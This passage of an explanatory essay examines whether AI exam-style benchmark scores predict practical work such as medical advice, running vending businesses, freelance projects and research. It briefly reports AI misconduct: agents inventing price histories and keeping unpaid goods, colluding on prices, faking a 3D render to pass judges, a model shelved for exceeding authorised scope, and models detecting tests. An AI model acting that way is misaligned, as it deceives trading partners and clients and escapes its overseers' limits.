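A computer estimates these numbers by adjusting the values for all the models and benchmarks until the predicted results are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues fix the difficulty of one easy benchmark at 0 to give the scale a reference point. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both tests, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

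To see whether the capability score predicts anything else, Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They worked out the relationship from about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon (a correlation of about 0.92), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Their formula gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

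This is the best evidence here that exam-like scores predict how well AI systems handle longer tasks. But the longer tasks are also tests, with set goals and clear rules for success. Some individual benchmarks were also useless for predicting performance on them. Results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, predicted time horizons less accurately than assigning every model the average would have, although few models had taken it. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models tended to do better on this benchmark than their capability scores predicted, and some of Google's did worse. They see this as weak evidence that companies train their models for different things, which would fit Sutskever's account.

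### Is the common factor like human g?

If Spearman had compared boys of 6 with boys of 16 without adjusting for age, shoe size would have correlated with Latin scores, because older boys have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Studies of AI models have a similar problem. Recent models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so benchmark scores would correlate even if the benchmarks had little else in common.

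Krakauer acknowledges this and gives two further differences from human testing. Models learn from much the same text, and developers train them with known benchmarks in mind. He also split the models by release date. One factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, so progress over several years can't be the whole explanation. It explained only 64% among four models released since September 2024. Krakauer suggests that newer models have begun to specialise, but four models are far too few to tell, because even unrelated scores would often give a figure near 60%.

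The wide range of models also makes the correlation with time horizons look more useful than it is. Someone choosing a model today will pick among the best ones, not between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other. If capability scores in that group were spread a quarter as widely as in the whole sample, range restriction would lower the correlation from 0.92 to about 0.5.

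Ilić and Gignac concluded that the common factor is closer to achievement than to intelligence, and compared it to crystallised intelligence in people. If they are right, the factor should predict models' performance better on familiar kinds of work than on new ones.

If exam scores correlated perfectly with job performance across models, the model with the best exam score would also be the best at the job. But all the models could still be bad at the job, so passing the exam would not show that a system can do it.

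### Puzzle scores and users' preferences

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) is less favourable to tests of AI intelligence. It compares models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher puzzle scores did not always get better ratings, nor did they get consistently good results on three more practical benchmarks, which included answering questions and extracting information from text.

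The evidence is two charts, and the main text gives no correlation coefficient. Some models are out of order on the charts, but this shows only that the correlation is below 1, which is the weakest sense of separability. It could be 0.2 or 0.8. If many models scored near zero on the harder puzzles, those puzzles could hardly distinguish between them, which would also hide a link.

Users' votes are also an imperfect measure of how useful a model is. People may prefer a friendly, well-organised answer to a correct one, especially if they can't check it. A weak link between puzzle scores and votes could therefore mean that the puzzles, the votes or both are poor measures of usefulness.

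Dhar and colleagues used puzzles and votes, whereas Ho and colleagues used a combined score and completed tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. Dhar and colleagues also want to judge models by their performance across many tasks, which agrees with Ho and colleagues' finding that a score from many benchmarks usually predicts time horizons better than a single benchmark does.

### What would count as predictive validity

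Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that matters. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines it for AI agents as the correlation between their ranks on a benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. Agents are systems that take a series of actions with tools instead of only answering a question. The easiest check is to hold back part of the benchmark and see whether the agents rank the same on it. Passing this check shows little, because the held-back tasks are of the same kind, but failing it is a serious problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that researchers need supporting assumptions to infer performance on new cases from a benchmark score, even when the new cases are a random sample of the same kind. Predicting a lawyer's performance from a bar exam score also requires such assumptions, because a lawyer's cases are not a random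 sample of exam questions.

In a convincing study, researchers would give many AI systems an exam with new questions, then have them do real work. People who didn't know the exam scores would judge the results. The researchers would also check whether AI systems and people with the same score do equally good work. Suppose lawyers who just pass an exam overlook 5% of the faulty clauses in contracts, while AI systems with the same score overlook 20%. The exam might still rank the systems correctly, but a law firm that relied on the human pass mark would overestimate how well they catch faulty clauses.

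Such a study would be hard to do well. With 12 leading models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Models from the same company also resemble one another, so 12 models provide less information than 12 unrelated people. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Their behaviour in an exam may therefore differ from their behaviour at work.

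To compare ordinary benchmarks with practical work, Roig tested 35 configurations of models on office tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. He changed the details each time so that models could not have memorised the answers. Newer models did not always beat older ones from the same family, even though their scores on ordinary benchmarks would suggest they should. He concludes that such benchmarks predict practical performance poorly. However, most of the models were small, and the office tasks were themselves a benchmark, made by the company he works for.

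*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real-world results that the scores are supposed to represent. For the American doctors' exam, researchers compared the scores of thousands of doctors with their patients' survival. Nobody seems to have done a similar study for an AI exam.

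## AI systems tested on decisions and paid work

Researchers also test AI systems on tasks that resemble a job much more than an exam does. A model can do far better on exam questions than on practical tasks, as one model's results from September 2026 show. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In July 2025 the best model had solved about 5% of an earlier version. GPT-6 Astra also ran a simulated vending machine for a year and ended with $15,515, about a quarter of what the simulation's makers think a good strategy could earn.

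A large gap between two scores may only mean that one test is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on one test of turning known software flaws into working attacks and 42.4% on another of much the same skill. To find out whether exams overstate practical ability, a researcher has to compare AI systems with people on the same task, or change only one condition between tests.

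### Medical advice with a person in between

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) varied who described the same medical cases to the same language models. Doctors wrote ten cases, including one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one of these cases, name the conditions they might have, and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, such as an internet search.

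When the models received the full written case, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people who used one.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. Roughly a quarter of cases went wrong because the person left out information or the model misinterpreted it. In at least another third, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the person left it out of the final answer. Of 30 conversations read closely, 16 began with a message that omitted something important. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

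Even when tested without human users, the models were much better at naming an illness than at deciding what to do about it. They chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using the models did so in less than 44.2%. Naming an illness was the easier task because a model could list several conditions and needed only one to be relevant.

Bean and colleagues also gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help, though 30 pairs of scores are too few to rule out a modest link. The models date from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date. Newer models may ask better questions, but they still depend on what a patient tells them.

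### Running a vending machine

An agent running a business faces the consequences of its earlier decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with real goods in Project Vend, an experiment with the testing company Andon Labs. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, in a later version in December 2025 one AI agent ran a large vending kiosk at the Wall Street Journal and a second supervised it as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

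Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) turned the business into a simulation. Each part of the work is simple, but the agents often got worse over long runs. Small error rates can have this effect. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. Real agents can repair many of their mistakes, so the calculation exaggerates the problem, but it shows why a system that passes every short test may still fail at a long task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agents, many about older models, and found that agents that were good at the separate steps did not reliably finish the whole task.

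Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a business for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs.

| Model | Result reported | Average balance |
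|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

Some early failures were plain errors of judgement. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, paid a supplier before agreeing what to order, and the supplier had gone out of business. The model also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. The best balance nearly doubled between February and September, but newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Chance could explain the difference, because the margin of error on Opus 5's average is about $2,100.

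The comparison with people is weak because it relies on a calculation rather than results from people who ran the machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, based on about $206 a day for 302 days. Someone who had to discover good prices and honest suppliers by trial and error might earn much less.

A final balance is also little help in explaining why an agent succeeded, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes. The paper lists newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket, some of which trace gains and losses to particular actions. Knowing the causes matters because some of the profit on Vending-Bench came from deceit. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A manager who did such things in a real business could lose her suppliers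 or be sued, so the balance may make the agents' decisions look better than they were.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers rather than simulated ones. In December 2026, eight of the online shops, including one for funeral programmes and one for translations, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. These eight may not be typical, and many people's new businesses also lose money at first. Without a comparison group of people who started with the same budget, the losses don't show that the AI systems chose worse than people would have.

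### Two measures of paid work

Two tests of paid work include a human comparison. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks like those in their own jobs, such as preparing a price quote for a customer who wants medical equipment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations.

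GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use nearly the same scoring rule. Experts compare the AI system's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which they judge the AI system's work to be at least as good. But the best scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares how the two tests work.

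| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written for the test | 240 past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Later results suggest that the longer projects don't explain the lower score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports that within the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music. The kind of output probably matters more than the length of the project, since language models have had far more practice with text than with 3D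 models.

Brand and Burnham report that the Remote Labor Index also originally gave models only one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a separate AI critic that sent bad work back. The best score rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. That is about 38 of the 240 projects, a sample small enough that chance could move the score by about five percentage points in either direction.

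Some of the rise must come from the models themselves. Under similar conditions in July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. However, Fable 5 costs more to run and had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

The verdicts depend on human judges. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sets the standard as whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and reports that three evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the early work was unacceptable, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

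The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. It ranked the models almost correctly, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. It built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still bad at operating such software.

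A high score on either test would not mean an AI system could do the whole job. Each task comes with complete instructions, and nobody changes the request partway through. An account manager also has to find out what the customer wants, but in the GDPval task that information is already in the instructions.

### Forecasts and research projects

AI systems have done well at forecasting. One has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on a website where people predict news events. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because the events had not happened yet. Part of its advantage may come from frequent updating. In the political tournament, the people who updated their forecasts most often were the most accurate, and a program can update every forecast every day. Luck also affects who wins a single season, so several high placings would be better evidence than one win.

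Unlike a forecaster, who is given a precise question, a researcher has to work out which smaller questions are worth asking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the characters that language models can take on, and the other was about how to detect that new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

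The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results came out, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to run into errors they could not resolve. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the agent's main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

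The agents failed mostly at deciding what to try and when to stop. Both began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

This is also evidence about whether AI systems choose informative interventions, as the café owner did when she tossed a coin to decide about her awning. A good experiment gives different results depending on which idea is right. Suppose a new method succeeds in 60% of cases and the old one in 50%. A trial of 20 cases will usually fail to show the difference, so a disappointing result is little reason to give up the method. The agents repeatedly gave up ideas on evidence like this.

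They did so even though AI reviewers, including one in the agents' own system, pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the weak design. The contrast resembles the one in EVR, who answered hypothetical problems soundly but made poor choices in his own life, although the cause may be quite different. The contrast may also be less striking than it looks, because both papers were bad and nobody knows whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one.

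The original authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem is probably not specific to one model. But they did not test a human researcher under the same six-day limit. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a capable doctoral student given six days might also have written a paper they would reject.

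### Missing ability, missing tools or inclination

An AI system may fail at a practical task because it lacks the ability, lacks tools or information, or tends to do something other than what its user wants. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one of them at a time.

If better tools or fuller information fix a failure, the system already had the ability. The programmer Simon Willison describes an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that kept the model's earlier reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. Similarly, the models in the medical experiment named the right conditions far more often when they received the whole case.

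Missing ability is the better explanation for many failures on the Remote Labor Index. By July 2026 the models had time, software and a critic, and the best one still fell short on 84% of projects. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Limited tools may still explain some failures, because professional programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computers the models used.

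Inclination is harder to study, because a system has to be able to do the right thing and still not do it. Stanovich draws the same distinction between what people can do and what they tend to do. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Authorised scope means the actions that the people in charge have permitted. An agent would exceed it if, for example, it had permission to test one company's computers and went on to break into another's. An agent that can break into a computer can presumably also leave it alone, so more skill would not solve the problem and might make it worse. But a system can also overstep a limit because it misunderstood it, which would be a failure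 of ability.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Breaking such a deal takes some business skill. The models had instructions to make as much money as they could, so their conduct may reflect those instructions as much as any lasting tendency.

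Inclination can also make a system too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese-language article from November, reports Andon Labs' findings about Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly considered whether the business was a test. It recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as how sales of each product respond to price. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated the event as a trap, which was partly right because the test does include such events. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

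Contamination usually raises scores, but here a model that had read about the test did badly. Its suspicion may have made it trade timidly, though nobody has shown this by running the model without the suspicion. If it did, the score understates what the model could earn in a business it believed was real. But a model that mistakes a real bankruptcy for a trap would make the same errors at work.

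One failure can have several causes. GPT-5.5 built a poor 3D model of the bathroom because it lacked the ability to do better, but it could have told the client so. Albayaydh and colleagues describe similar behavior in some older agents, which made up plausible values for missing information when they could have asked the user.

### Whether practice is catching up with exams

AI systems are getting better at practical tasks by most of these measures. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. The best balance on Vending-Bench 2 rose from about 13% of Andon Labs' estimate for a human in February 2026 to about 25% in September. Kirgis and colleagues have reported on only two questions, which is too few to show a trend in research skill yet.

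Exam scores rose faster than scores on freelance work. The best models scored about 5% on the hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025 and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, in October, a difference of less than 3 percentage points. By the following summer and autumn, the best scores were 97.6% and 15.8%, a difference of more than 80 points. The freelance figure is from July and an older model, so newer systems may already have narrowed the gap. The gap will also tend to shrink from now on simply because 97.6% can hardly rise any further.

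The gap was much smaller for office work with complete instructions, where AI systems' work matched or beat a professional's on 74% of GDPval tasks in February 2026. AI would therefore look more capable to an employer who wants a report from a clear brief than to one who wants a product animation or someone to run a shop.

These results partly support the strongest sense of separability, in which some process produces one ability without the other. Training has produced near-perfect scores in mathematics but much weaker results in business and freelance design. The support is only partial because models do have some practical ability. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000, and models with higher combined scores across many benchmarks also tend to complete longer tasks.

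Clients' spending could eventually provide another measure. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients may be paying more because AI makes more ambitious projects possible, or because they still need people to check and finish its output.
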